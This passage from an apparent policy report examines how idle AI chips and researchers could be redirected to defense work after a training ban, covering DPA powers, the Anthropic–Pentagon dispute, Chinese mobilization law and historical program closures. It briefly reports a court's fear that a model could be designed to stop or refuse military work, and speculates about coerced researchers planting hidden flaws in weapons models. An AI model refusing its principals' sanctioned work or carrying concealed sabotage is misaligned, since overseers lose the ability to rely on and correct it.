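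Classified work takes much longer. The operator has to separate the secret machines from other customers', control who enters the building, hire technicians with clearances, and encrypt the links with approved equipment. Government assessors then test the system before an official authorizes it. Microsoft announced in December 2020 that it had built its cloud regions for Top Secret data, and it opened them to customers in August 2021, after eight months of approval. Those regions were designed for secret data, but a shared commercial building might need new walls and wiring first, and some buildings would never qualify.

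Location rules out some capacity. American agencies would be reluctant to process secrets in a data center in the Gulf, even one with American chips. Ownership is a smaller problem, but it would slow the transfer of computing to defense programs. Frontier labs rent much of their compute from cloud companies, which may have borrowed against the chips. If a lab stopped training, it might still owe years of rent, and it could pass the machines to a defense contractor only if its lease allowed that.

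Owners with few customers would rather rent out their chips at a steep discount than switch them off, so a defense agency could get a bargain. A site with 100,000 H100s draws around 140 megawatts, including cooling. At $70 per megawatt-hour, that electricity would cost $86 million a year, while the chips cost about $3 billion at the price Scher and colleagues give. Any rent above roughly 10 cents per chip per hour would therefore cover the power bill. Many large power contracts also require the customer to pay for a minimum amount of electricity even if it uses less.

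The chips would also wear out. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, faulty chips and memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days. That is about nine faults a year for every 100 chips, although many of the affected chips probably went back into service. Companies usually expect to use AI servers for five or six years, partly because better ones replace them. If a ban stopped the design of faster chips, there would be much less reason to replace old ones, so chips idled in 2027 could still be worth using well into the 2030s.

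### Data centers on US military land

The Army is trying to get some of these facilities built on its bases. In March 2026 it conditionally chose two developers, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026). Carlyle, an investment firm, would build on 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss in Texas. CyrusOne, a data center company, would build on 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah.

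The developers would pay for everything from construction to removal. In return for the land, the Army would get a dedicated share of the computing for AI weapons systems and decision-making software, The Washington Times (2026) reported. The leases would run for 50 years, according to Bloomberg's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026).

A local utility told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the Army projected a demand of 3 gigawatts for the planned Fort Bliss data center, while *Rep. Escobar Letter to SECARMY on Fort Bliss Data Center* (Escobar, 2026) gave a figure of nearly 2.5 gigawatts. At 3 gigawatts, 5% of the site's power would run about 100,000 H100s, enough for all the narrow training in the generous estimate above.

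The money reported so far would not pay for anything like this. 李's *以土地换算力* ("trading land for computing power") cites a Financial Times figure of about $2 billion per site. Epoch AI puts the cost of Horinger, a site of only 170 megawatts, at $6.4 billion including chips. The $2 billion may cover only a first phase, or buildings without chips.

The Army expected Fort Bliss to begin operating in fiscal 2027, which ends that September, and Dugway two years later. That schedule looks ambitious. In May, Escobar, who represents El Paso in Congress, wrote that the project's energy supply was unresolved and that the Army had not completed its assessments of terrorism and other physical threats. The Army expected to finish the environmental review by the end of the year. In October the Fort Bliss project was still being planned, while Oracle and Meta were building large data centers nearby, according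 to *New Mexico and El Paso Spent Millions on Climate Plans* (Mendoza-Moyers and Ratje, 2026).

A House committee added language to the defense spending bill requiring scrutiny of data centers on military bases, according to Picon (2026), *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*.

The Army has nevertheless widened the program. In late November it offered land at nine bases, including Fort Bragg and Fort Hood (Cook, 2026, *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*). The leases would last 25 years and could be extended. Developers must propose a power plant, with or without a data center. The site must be able to restore power within an hour of a grid failure and run for at least 14 days. Proposals are due on January 18, 2027. The Air Force has also invited developers to several of its bases, but most of the newer projects had no contracts by August.

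If a ban came in 2027, these sites would have little computing to offer, but they might still be useful as secure buildings for chips from elsewhere. A defense program could buy servers from a lab at a discount and install them on a base, if the ban's rules on moving chips allowed it.

### Where idle mining machines went

Cryptocurrency provides two good records of what happens when a large amount of computing suddenly loses its purpose. Miners use machines to compete to solve a mathematical puzzle, and the winner earns new coins.

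China's government began a crackdown on bitcoin mining in May 2021, and provincial authorities closed mines over the following weeks. The network's total computing power fell by about half between mid-May and early July. By December it had passed its old peak. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated where the computing was, using data from the pools in which miners share their earnings:

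| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% |
| Russia | 7% | 11% | 5% |

The August figure of zero for China is almost certainly wrong. Miners can disguise their location, and China's share was back above 20% by September, far too soon to have rebuilt that many mines. Some operators had probably hidden for the summer. The rise in the American share includes new machines as well as ones that owners shipped from China. Kazakhstan took in many miners but then ran short of electricity, and its share fell back as authorities cut off the miners' power.

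Practically all of these machines went back to mining bitcoin, because a bitcoin chip can perform only one calculation. The case therefore shows that hardware can move between countries in about six months, but it shows very little about whether hardware can be put to other uses.

Ethereum's miners are a better comparison because they mostly used graphics cards, which can run many kinds of program. On September 15, 2022, Ethereum stopped using mining, a change its developers had announced years before. Its miners had been making roughly 900 trillion guesses a second.

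Ethereum's miners could switch most easily to Ethereum Classic, a smaller coin with a nearly identical puzzle. Its computing power jumped from around 60 trillion guesses a second to a peak near 300 trillion, then fell to about 150 trillion within weeks. So about a quarter of Ethereum's old computing moved there at first, and only about a tenth stayed. Some more moved to other coins, but the rewards could not support so many miners. Miners switched off most of the cards or put them on the second-hand market, where gamers bought them cheaply.

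A few companies did move into AI. Hive, a Canadian miner with about 38,000 Nvidia cards, began renting some of them out for other work. CoreWeave, once a large Ethereum miner, became one of the biggest AI cloud companies, but it had started buying data center chips well before the switch. Most mining cards had too little memory for large AI models, and miners had connected them with cheap, slow links.

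In both cases, owners first moved their machines to the most similar paid work that required no changes, then switched many of them off when that work didn't cover the cost of electricity. For an idle AI data center, that work is serving commercial customers. Defense agencies would compete for the remaining capacity. They would have an easier time than anyone who wanted to run AI on old mining cards, because a frontier lab's chips already have the memory and links that defense models need.

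### China's shortage of chips

Chinese agencies would have less spare computing. Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger has 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Even the top of that range is an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, which Epoch AI projects will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

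The national totals are small too. Huawei had sold 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026, and each has about three quarters of the capacity of an H100. Together they have the capacity of about 690,000 H100s, less than Colossus 2 alone. China's total stock is larger, because it also has older Huawei chips and Nvidia chips.

*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Huawei would make less than half as much as Nvidia even if it increased production a hundredfold by 2027, which implies a gap of more than 200 times. The two estimates may use different base years, but either would leave China short of chips for years.

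Memory is a large part of the problem. AI chips need a fast type called high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable supply as Huawei in 2026 but only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, though, the compute Nvidia gets from each gigabyte of memory would grow from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times.

Chinese companies make up for some of the shortage by renting computing abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts the rented capacity at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A ban would also idle part of that capacity, but the Chinese military could hardly send its secrets to foreign data centers.

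Chinese defense programs would therefore have to draw mainly on domestic sites, where civilian companies would also be looking for spare chips. Phone surveillance, for example, would put much more pressure on computing in China than in the US. Transcribing and reading every call once for China's 1.4 billion people would take about 55,000 H100-equivalents, or two thirds of Horinger. The same program for the whole US population would take a little over 1% of Colossus 2.

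## Could a government take over the idle data centers and assign the people?

A government in a hurry might not wait for owners to offer their chips or for researchers to apply for jobs. American law already lets the Pentagon require a commercial data center to serve it before other customers. The president also has stronger powers over industry, which presidents have rarely used since the Korean War. No American law now in force would let the government order a civilian researcher to work on weapons. China's government has broader powers over people and machines, but there is little public evidence that it has used them on AI companies.

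### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950 so that military orders would not have to wait behind civilian ones. Title I gives the government powers to direct what companies supply, and the mildest is priority. A federal agency puts a rating on its order, and the supplier must fill that order before any unrated work. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*, a law firm's note to clients, says this rating system probably affects contractors more widely than any other part of the act. The Pentagon has estimated that it places about 300,000 rated orders a year.

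The government's power to have its orders filled first already covers software and computer services, according to Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026). A rated order to an AI company would get the government the same product as everyone else, only sooner. That wouldn't help at an idle data center, where no other customers are waiting. It would help if commercial customers had already taken the capacity that training used to occupy.

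The president can also require any company he finds capable of filling a defense order to accept it. Federal regulations let a company refuse in some cases, unless the Commerce Department overrules it. A company can refuse if it doesn't supply the item or service, if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it makes only for its own use and hasn't sold in the past two years.

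That last ground could matter after a ban. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out chips, so they could hardly claim that they don't provide computing as a service. A company that had built a cluster purely to train its own models would have a better argument, though Commerce could overrule it. Willfully disobeying an order carries a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The fine is too small to matter to a frontier lab, but the prison term would matter to its executives.

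The broadest power is to allocate "materials, services, and facilities." During the Korean War, the government used it to divide aluminum, copper and other metals between military and civilian factories. During the pandemic, the Trump and Biden administrations used it to redirect medical supplies, vaccines and test kits. Presidents have otherwise rarely used it since the 1950s, according to James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, whom Rozenshtein cites. Under current rules, an agency can order a "set-aside," which requires a company to reserve part of its capacity for future defense orders. A set-aside could require a cloud company to hold 20,000 H100s for the Pentagon, for example.

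Judges have rarely had to decide the limits of the stronger powers, compelled acceptance and allocation, partly because the government seldom needs them. Most suppliers want its business and have no reason to sue over a paying order.

An idle data center would be one of the easier cases for the government. Rozenshtein thinks a government demand gets harder to defend the further it moves from priority access to a product the company already sells. Federal agencies say they can make companies accept orders for products the companies don't normally make. Baker replies that Congress should have said so clearly if it wanted agencies to have that power, and it didn't. The Supreme Court has also become skeptical of agencies that find vast powers in vague wording. An order for idle computing at a company that already rents it out avoids most of this dispute, since the company would not have to design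 anything new or turn away a paying customer.

Idle chips may not meet one of the law's conditions, though. According to *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, the president must find that a material is scarce and critical, and that the military can't get it otherwise without seriously disrupting the civilian market. AI chips might be plentiful after a ban on training. The statute ties this test to controlling a material's general distribution, so it may not cover an order aimed at one data center, but the owner's lawyers would certainly raise it.

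Title I doesn't apply to individual researchers. Its priority clause covers contracts and orders "other than contracts of employment," so the president can't use it to make someone accept a job. He could require a lab to take a defense contract, and the lab could then assign its staff to the work, but they could resign. The act also allows for a pool of industry executives whom the government can call on in a crisis, but they are all volunteers.

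Another part of the act, Title VII, lets the government demand information from companies. Rozenshtein notes that the Biden administration used it to make AI companies report on their training and safety testing. After a ban, a president could try to use it to find out who had idle chips.

In 2026 the administration has mostly used the DPA to spend money. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes a $1 billion fund, created in 2025, that has gone toward coal plants, power lines and a gas pipeline. Projects with published amounts total about $590 million. The remaining $410 million or so could rent about 23,000 H100s for a year at $2 an hour each, but the White House and Republicans in Congress intended the fund for fossil fuels.

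### Is the act still in force?

The Defense Production Act (DPA) is still in force, but most of it is due to expire on December 11, 2026. The original date was September 30. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), the text prepared for a stopgap funding law, moved it to December 11. The president signed that law on September 2, according to Smith's *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (2026). Congress does not appear to have passed a longer renewal by December 5.

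The House Financial Services Committee voted 41–0 in April for a bill that would renew the act until September 2031 and restrict Title I to national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. Presidents can declare national emergencies themselves, so the restriction is less strict than it sounds. The bill had no Senate companion by mid-August, but *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Davidson, 2026) proposed adding it to the annual defense bill instead.

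Another lapse is quite possible, but a permanent end would be surprising. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and two lapses in the past 40 years. The first lapse ran from October 1990 to August 1991, through the Gulf War, and the second was in October and November 2025.

A few sections of the Defense Production Act never expire. One lets competing companies coordinate on defense needs, with the president's approval, without breaking antitrust law. President Trump seems to have used it on June 11, when he signed a memorandum on munitions. The finding quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* closely follows that section's wording. Rival labs could voluntarily use this section to pool idle chips for a defense program.

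### Buying or seizing a data center

The original DPA also let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953. A president can't restore that power by executive order. In 1952, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress.

Congress has granted the government some power to take over data centers. Under eminent domain, the government can take private property for public use if it pays fair compensation, and the military can use this power to acquire land and buildings. Once the government files a declaration in court and deposits its estimate of the price, it owns the site, even if the dispute over the price lasts for years. A separate law from 1948 lets the president take over the plant of a company that refuses certain military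 orders. That law covers "articles or materials," so the government would have to persuade a court that computing time qualifies.

The government can take over a business temporarily, too. In 1942 the Army took over the Kimball Laundry in Omaha and ran it for soldiers until 1946. The Supreme Court later ruled that the owners deserved payment for the customers they had lost as well as for the use of the plant. A data center already idled by a ban would have few customers to lose, so the government would owe its owners less.

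A ban would probably make AI chips much cheaper to seize, because compensation normally follows market value. But it could also make seizure unnecessary, since owners might be willing to rent out a whole site for little more than the cost of its electricity. Going to court would still be useful if an owner refused on principle or another tenant had a long lease.

### Could the government draft specialists?

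The United States requires most men aged 18 to 25 to register for a possible draft, but the president's power to call them up ended in 1973, and Congress would have to restore it. Even then, an ordinary draft would miss most of the people a defense program would want, since many researchers are still finishing a doctorate at 26.

Drafting people by profession has a precedent. Congress approved a special draft of doctors and dentists in 1950, and the Selective Service System still keeps a standby plan for medical workers, which Congress would have to activate. In 2004 the agency acknowledged that it was considering a similar plan for computer specialists and linguists, but the Pentagon had not asked for one and it was never adopted.

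These schemes would all put people in uniform. The Thirteenth Amendment forbids involuntary servitude, but the Supreme Court held in 1918 that this does not include military service. A law that assigned civilians to particular employers would be much harder to defend under the Constitution. Franklin Roosevelt asked for such a law in 1944, during World War II, and the House passed a version in 1945, but it never became law.

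Military reservists are an exception, because the president can order them to active duty. A few people at the labs are reservists, including some who left the forces recently and still owe years of reserve service. They would make up a very small share of the roughly 3,000 frontier researchers in the United States. To compel the rest, the government would need a new law and then a security clearance for each conscript.

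### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The closest thing to a test of these powers on an AI company came in 2026. Anthropic's July 2025 contract with the Pentagon barred the military from using the company's model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. But in January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use."

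Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on Tuesday, February 24, and gave him until Friday to accept. He warned that the government would otherwise use the DPA. Anthropic refused on Thursday.

It wasn't clear what a DPA order would have required. One possibility Rozenshtein considered was that the government might have demanded the same model without the contract's restrictions. The government could then have argued that it wanted an existing product on different terms, while Anthropic could have replied that it sold no such product to anyone. Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the DPA applies to AI, thought neither side had a "slam dunk," but Rozenshtein thought the DPA's broad wording on allocation favored the government.

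The government might instead have demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove the limits it learned in training. A retrained model looks much more like a new product. Rozenshtein compares this demand to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. One judge rejected such an attempt, though the FBI was relying on a weaker law. Forced retraining would also raise the unsettled question of whether the First Amendment protects a company's choices about how its model behaves.

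No court had to decide, because the administration dropped the DPA threat on February 27. Instead, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* that Amazon and Google, which both supply Anthropic's computing, are Pentagon contractors. Taken literally, Hegseth's order would have cut Anthropic off from that computing.

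They found only one earlier public use of these powers, against a Swiss cybersecurity company with reported Russian ties. They also mocked the government for treating Claude as both indispensable and too dangerous to keep within a single week. American forces reportedly used Claude in strikes on Iran hours after Trump announced the ban.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the later steps, citing the court's opinion. Hegseth signed a formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic learned of it by email the next day. On March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

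Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and they disagreed:

| | Section 3252 (defense procurement) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to the company | None | Normally 30 days |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | August 2026: unlawful retaliation | September 25, 2026: lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
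| Result | Judge blocked the designation, the government-wide ban and the order against contractors | Pentagon can keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic's products were not a meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The majority in Washington thought the Pentagon's decision was reasonable. Judge Gregory Katsas warned that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). Endrias and Rozenshtein had predicted that the designation would not hold up. They assumed Hegseth had used Section 3252, and they were right about that law, but he had also used the other law.

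Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by November 20. The Pentagon's own exclusion of Claude remains in force.

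### Pressure without seizure

Baker has argued that a government may get its way just by having a power, without ever using it. Rozenshtein applied this to Hegseth, saying that he didn't need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change what a company did.

The threat didn't work on Anthropic, and its effect on other labs is hard to judge. According to Rozenshtein, other leading companies had already agreed to the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work before the deadline, and xAI had agreed for classified work too, so the February 24 threat can't explain those decisions. OpenAI and Google signed classified agreements afterward. They had seen what might happen if they refused, but they also had ordinary commercial reasons to sign.

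The punishment was also a poor way to gain capacity. Hegseth wanted fewer limits on the military's use of Claude, but he ended up ordering his department to remove it. Blacklisting a company can frighten its competitors, but it also moves the company's engineers and chips away from defense work.

A similar threat would probably be more effective after a ban. Anthropic could refuse in February because it had a fast-growing commercial business, though it says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost sales. A lab with idle chips, years of rent to pay and no new model to sell would be in a much weaker position. If the Washington ruling stands, a lab that insists on conditions could also lose the Pentagon and its contractors as customers just when it needed them.

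The US government is unlikely to formally seize the idle data centers. Officials would more likely offer a contract and mention the Defense Production Act, and most companies would sign.

### What Chinese law allows

China's main law on the subject is the National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010. Its powers take effect when the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, orders full or partial mobilization. Local governments can then requisition civilian equipment, buildings and other property if military reserves fall short, with compensation for losses. They can also assign men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 to "national defense duties," which cover supporting military operations, wartime relief work and helping keep public order. The law doesn't mention writing software for weapons, but an official could easily count that work as support for military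 operations.

A 2020 revision of a related law, the National Defense Law, added threats to China's "development interests" to the grounds for mobilization. That phrase is broad enough to cover a foreign chip embargo or the discovery that a rival was cheating on an AI ban.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 applies in peacetime. Article 7 requires all organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with national intelligence work. Article 17 lets intelligence officers, with approval, requisition or take priority use of vehicles, communications equipment, premises and buildings, but they must pay for the use. Lawyers disagree about how far Article 7 goes, and other articles require agencies to respect people's rights. The law would support a demand to host a surveillance program much better than a demand to design a drone.

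China's military-civil fusion is a policy rather than a single law. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in the mid-2010s to get civilian companies and universities working on military technology. It works mainly through research grants, shared laboratories, and rules that make it easier for private companies to bid for military contracts.

### What China has done in practice

There is no public record of China ordering a national mobilization under the 2010 law or requisitioning an AI company's data center. Officials have requisitioned goods under other laws. In February 2020, the city of Dali seized a shipment of masks bound for Chongqing, and higher authorities made it return them. That shows local governments will use such powers in an emergency, but a data center is much harder to take over than a shipment of masks.

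The military's purchases are much better documented. CSET studied nearly 3,000 AI contract notices that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. Of the suppliers that won at least two contracts, roughly three quarters reported no state ownership. So the PLA seems able to get a good deal of AI work from private companies by paying for it.

The evidence about the frontier labs comes largely from the US government, which is an interested party. In June 2025 a senior US official told reporters that DeepSeek had willingly helped China's military and intelligence services, and that it appeared more than 150 times in PLA procurement records. Some of those mentions may only mean that a supplier had installed DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download. PLA-linked researchers had earlier built a military chatbot on Meta's Llama without Meta's permission. In January 2025 the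 US government put Zhipu, another Chinese lab, on a trade blacklist for allegedly aiding military modernization, and the Pentagon added Tencent to its list of Chinese military companies. Both companies rejected the accusations, as did Alibaba when it faced similar claims in a White House memo later that year.

Travel controls are the clearest sign that the Chinese state treats AI researchers as a national resource. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The Information reported soon after that some DeepSeek employees had handed over their passports and could not travel freely. These measures keep people in China, but they don't assign anyone to a weapons program. They would still matter after a ban, because a researcher who can't leave has fewer ways to refuse an unwelcome offer.

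### Do Chinese researchers avoid military work?

There is no Chinese counterpart to the open letters at Google and OpenAI, and no good survey of Chinese AI researchers' willingness to do military work. The lack of protest isn't much evidence of support, since organizing a protest against the PLA would be dangerous. Some people are clearly willing. In 2018 the Beijing Institute of Technology chose 31 school leavers from more than 5,000 candidates for a course on intelligent weapons.

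Companies have sometimes publicly distanced themselves from military uses of their products. In 2022 the drone maker DJI suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine, saying it did not want its products used in combat, and the robot maker Unitree signed an international pledge not to weaponize its general-purpose robots. Both companies had commercial reasons to do this, since they sell heavily abroad. Both armies in Ukraine still flew DJI drones, and in 2024 the PLA exercised with an armed robot dog that looked very much like one of Unitree's, though Unitree denied selling to the military.

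People also leave Chinese defense work for better pay. In 2018 a state rocket institute went to labor arbitration to get back Zhang Xiaoping, an engine designer who had moved to a private launch company. The institute argued that his departure could hurt China's lunar program, and the case caused an uproar online over how little the institute had paid him. Secrecy law gives the state some hold over people who leave classified posts, because it limits their choice of employer and their travel abroad for a period afterward. But these limits only apply to people who have held classified jobs, which most staff at DeepSeek or Alibaba presumably haven't.

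Many other Chinese researchers work in the United States, beyond the practical reach of these laws. They may stay for pay, family or other reasons, so they can't be counted as refusing military work.

### Machines are easier to take over than research

Chips work the same for any operator. A government that took over a data center would need passwords, spare parts and technicians, and a hostile owner could make the first weeks difficult. But many people know how to run a data center, and officials could see at once whether the machines were working.

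Research is much harder to supervise. A manager can check that someone came to work and ran the experiments, but not whether they kept their best idea to themselves. Coercion sometimes works, though. In the late 1930s the Soviet secret police put arrested engineers in prison design bureaus, where Andrei Tupolev and his team designed the Tu-2, one of the better bombers of World War II. They worked under threat, with freedom as a possible reward, and flying the plane would show whether the design was good. Few AI projects have such a clear test, and an engineer in a free country can go to another employer.

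Unwilling researchers could also do harm. In upholding the ban on Claude, Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it doing work the military considered necessary (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon would have more reason to fear this from people it had forced to work than from a company it pays. One of them could leave a weakness in a target recognition model that no one noticed until the weapon was in use. Cyber work would be the easiest to compel because its results can be tested quickly, but even there a supervisor couldn't tell whether a researcher had found a better exploit and said nothing.

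## What happened to staff and plant when earlier programs were banned or closed?

When governments banned or closed large technical programs, people and equipment mostly went to whatever paying use required the least retraining or rebuilding. Shipyards finished some half-built battlecruisers as aircraft carriers in the 1920s. American germ warfare laboratories turned to medical research, many Soviet weapons scientists went into business, and physicists whose giant particle accelerator was canceled in 1993 went to universities, industry and finance.

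### Battlecruisers that became aircraft carriers

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922 to end a race to build battleships and battlecruisers (faster ships with battleship guns but thinner armor). The treaty stopped most construction of both. The United States had to give up 13 unfinished ships.

The treaty restricted aircraft carriers, which were still experimental, much less than other large warships. It let each country convert two of the large warships it would otherwise have scrapped into carriers of up to 33,000 tons. The US Navy chose Lexington and Saratoga, two battlecruisers that were at most about a third complete. A battlecruiser's long hull and powerful engines suited a carrier, which needs a long deck and has to steam fast into the wind to launch aircraft.

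The conversions were slow and expensive. The Navy ordered them in July 1922, and the ships entered service at the end of 1927 at a cost of about $45 million each. Each ship came to 36,000 tons, and the Navy justified the excess with a clause that allowed 3,000 extra tons for protecting existing ships against air and submarine attack.

Japan chose the battlecruisers Akagi and Amagi for conversion into aircraft carriers. An earthquake wrecked Amagi's hull in September 1923, so the navy substituted Kaga, a battleship it had been about to scrap. Akagi entered service in 1927 and Kaga in 1928. Both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor.

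The other 11 American ships did not become carriers. The Navy sank one, Washington, as a target in 1924 and had the rest broken up. The Army took 20 of the ships' 16-inch guns for coastal forts.

The Fore River shipyard in Massachusetts and New York Shipbuilding in New Jersey had five more years of work on the two carriers. Newport News in Virginia lost its battlecruisers and turned to civilian jobs, including a refit of the ocean liner Leviathan. William Cramp & Sons in Philadelphia, one of the country's oldest naval builders, closed in 1927.

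The yards soon got more naval work building cruisers. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but set no limit on their number, so the navies began competing to build cruisers of that size. A second treaty, in 1930, capped the American, British and Japanese totals.

The navies owned the unfinished ships, wanted carriers and could pay for the work, so only the treaty's quota limited how many hulls they converted into carriers. Cruisers had no quota, and the yards built as many as their governments would buy.

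### The American biological weapons program

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and restricted the military's work to defenses such as vaccines. Two large sites lost most of their purpose as a result. Fort Detrick in Maryland had done the research, and part of Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas had produced the weapons.

Pine Bluff was the easiest site to convert because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted a laboratory for studying the effects of toxic chemicals. The White House announced in January 1971 that the agency would get the Arkansas site. GAO (1972) reported that the FDA would use all of the scientists and technicians and most of the other staff. The FDA expected to finish moving them onto its own programs by June 1972, two and a half years after Nixon's decision. It had a strong reason to take the people and the buildings together, since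 it could not otherwise have acquired such a facility in the foreseeable future.

Fort Detrick's laboratories were 40 times larger. GAO listed the size of the site and its workforce, and the difficulty of finding an agency to take it, among the problems. In March 1971 Senator Charles Mathias of Maryland proposed turning it into a cancer research center. His proposal came with letters of support from eminent cancer specialists, which the Cancer History Project republished in *Proposal to Convert Fort Detrick to a Cancer Research Facility* (2021).

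Nixon agreed that October. In remarks at the base, published by the American Presidency Project, he acknowledged that declaring the site surplus would have cost the area jobs and that local politicians had been anxious to prevent this.

The cancer center opened in June 1972 with 21 employees and had 193 three months later, according to DeVine's *Frederick National Laboratory Celebrates 40 Years*. A private contractor, Litton Bionetics, ran it. It is unclear how many of the 193 had worked for the Army. By the time the center opened, anyone at Detrick who hoped to work there had waited more than two and a half years since the ban.

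The military kept part of the site. Earlier in 1969, the Army had set up a medical institute at Detrick, USAMRIID, building on a unit that had studied defenses against biological weapons there since 1956. The institute still works on vaccines and treatments at the base. Some weapons scientists could therefore move to defensive work at Detrick. Someone who knows how to make an agent survive in the air also knows a good deal about how to detect it and protect people from it. William Patrick, who had led offensive work at Detrick, stayed on in biological defense until 1986.

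Specialized plant was harder to reuse. Building 470, a seven-story tower at Detrick, was designed around two 2,500-gallon fermentors for growing bacteria. The Army transferred it to the National Cancer Institute in 1988, and demolition crews took it down in 2003.

### Soviet weapons scientists after 1991

The Soviet weapons institutes ran out of money rather than being closed by a treaty. State funding for Russian science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a 2004 lecture. Western governments feared that weapons designers in need of money would sell their skills to Iran, Iraq or North Korea.

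The number of people depends on how "weapons scientist" is defined. *Swords into Market Shares* (Schweitzer, 2000) estimates that nearly a million people worked in the weapons and missile complex, of whom 60,000 had skills that a hostile state might want: 30,000 in aerospace, 20,000 in nuclear work and 10,000 in chemical and biological work. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001) gives a range of 30,000 to 75,000 senior scientists.

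Officials in Washington had started from a far smaller figure, about 500, because they believed only a handful of people could lead a weapons program. Schweitzer thinks they were badly wrong. Most of the countries concerned already had program leaders but were short of engineers and technicians who had made real weapons work. A defense program hiring from the AI labs might have similar gaps, and could make good use of people far less prominent than the labs' best-known researchers.

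Institutes shrank at very different rates. The figures below come from interviews with directors and researchers, so they are approximate.

| Institute | Earlier staff | Later staff | Loss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow missile defense institute | More than 10,000 | 2,500 (late 1990s) | At least 75% | Schweitzer |
| Applied Microbiology | About 2,700 | 1,350 (1996) | 50% | National Research Council |
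| Lebedev Physics Institute | 3,500 | 2,500 (1996) | 29% | National Research Council |
| Institute of Chemical Physics, Chernogolovka | 2,500 | 1,800 (1996) | 28% | National Research Council |
| Arzamas-16 (nuclear weapons) | 25,000 | 20,000 (1996) | 20% | National Research Council |

The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996) found that institutes under the defense and atomic energy ministries generally lost fewer people than those of the Academy of Sciences. The missile defense institute was a major exception. To stay open, it rented four floors to Chinese traders, who stored leather jackets and furs there.

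Few of the people who left went abroad. Slightly over 2,000 people a year emigrated from Russia's science sector from 1990 through 1993, when the country had close to a million scientists and engineers. More went into Russian business. Several directors told the National Research Council that many of their best people had taken nontechnical commercial jobs, and that young people were the most likely to leave. By 1996, the average age of staff at several institutes was over 50.

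Schweitzer, who had run the main grant program, estimated at the end of the 1990s that a third of the 60,000 core specialists were still doing weapons work, a third had retired or gone into business, and a third were still in their laboratories looking for civilian uses for their skills, largely on foreign grants. These are round numbers, but nobody seems to have better ones.

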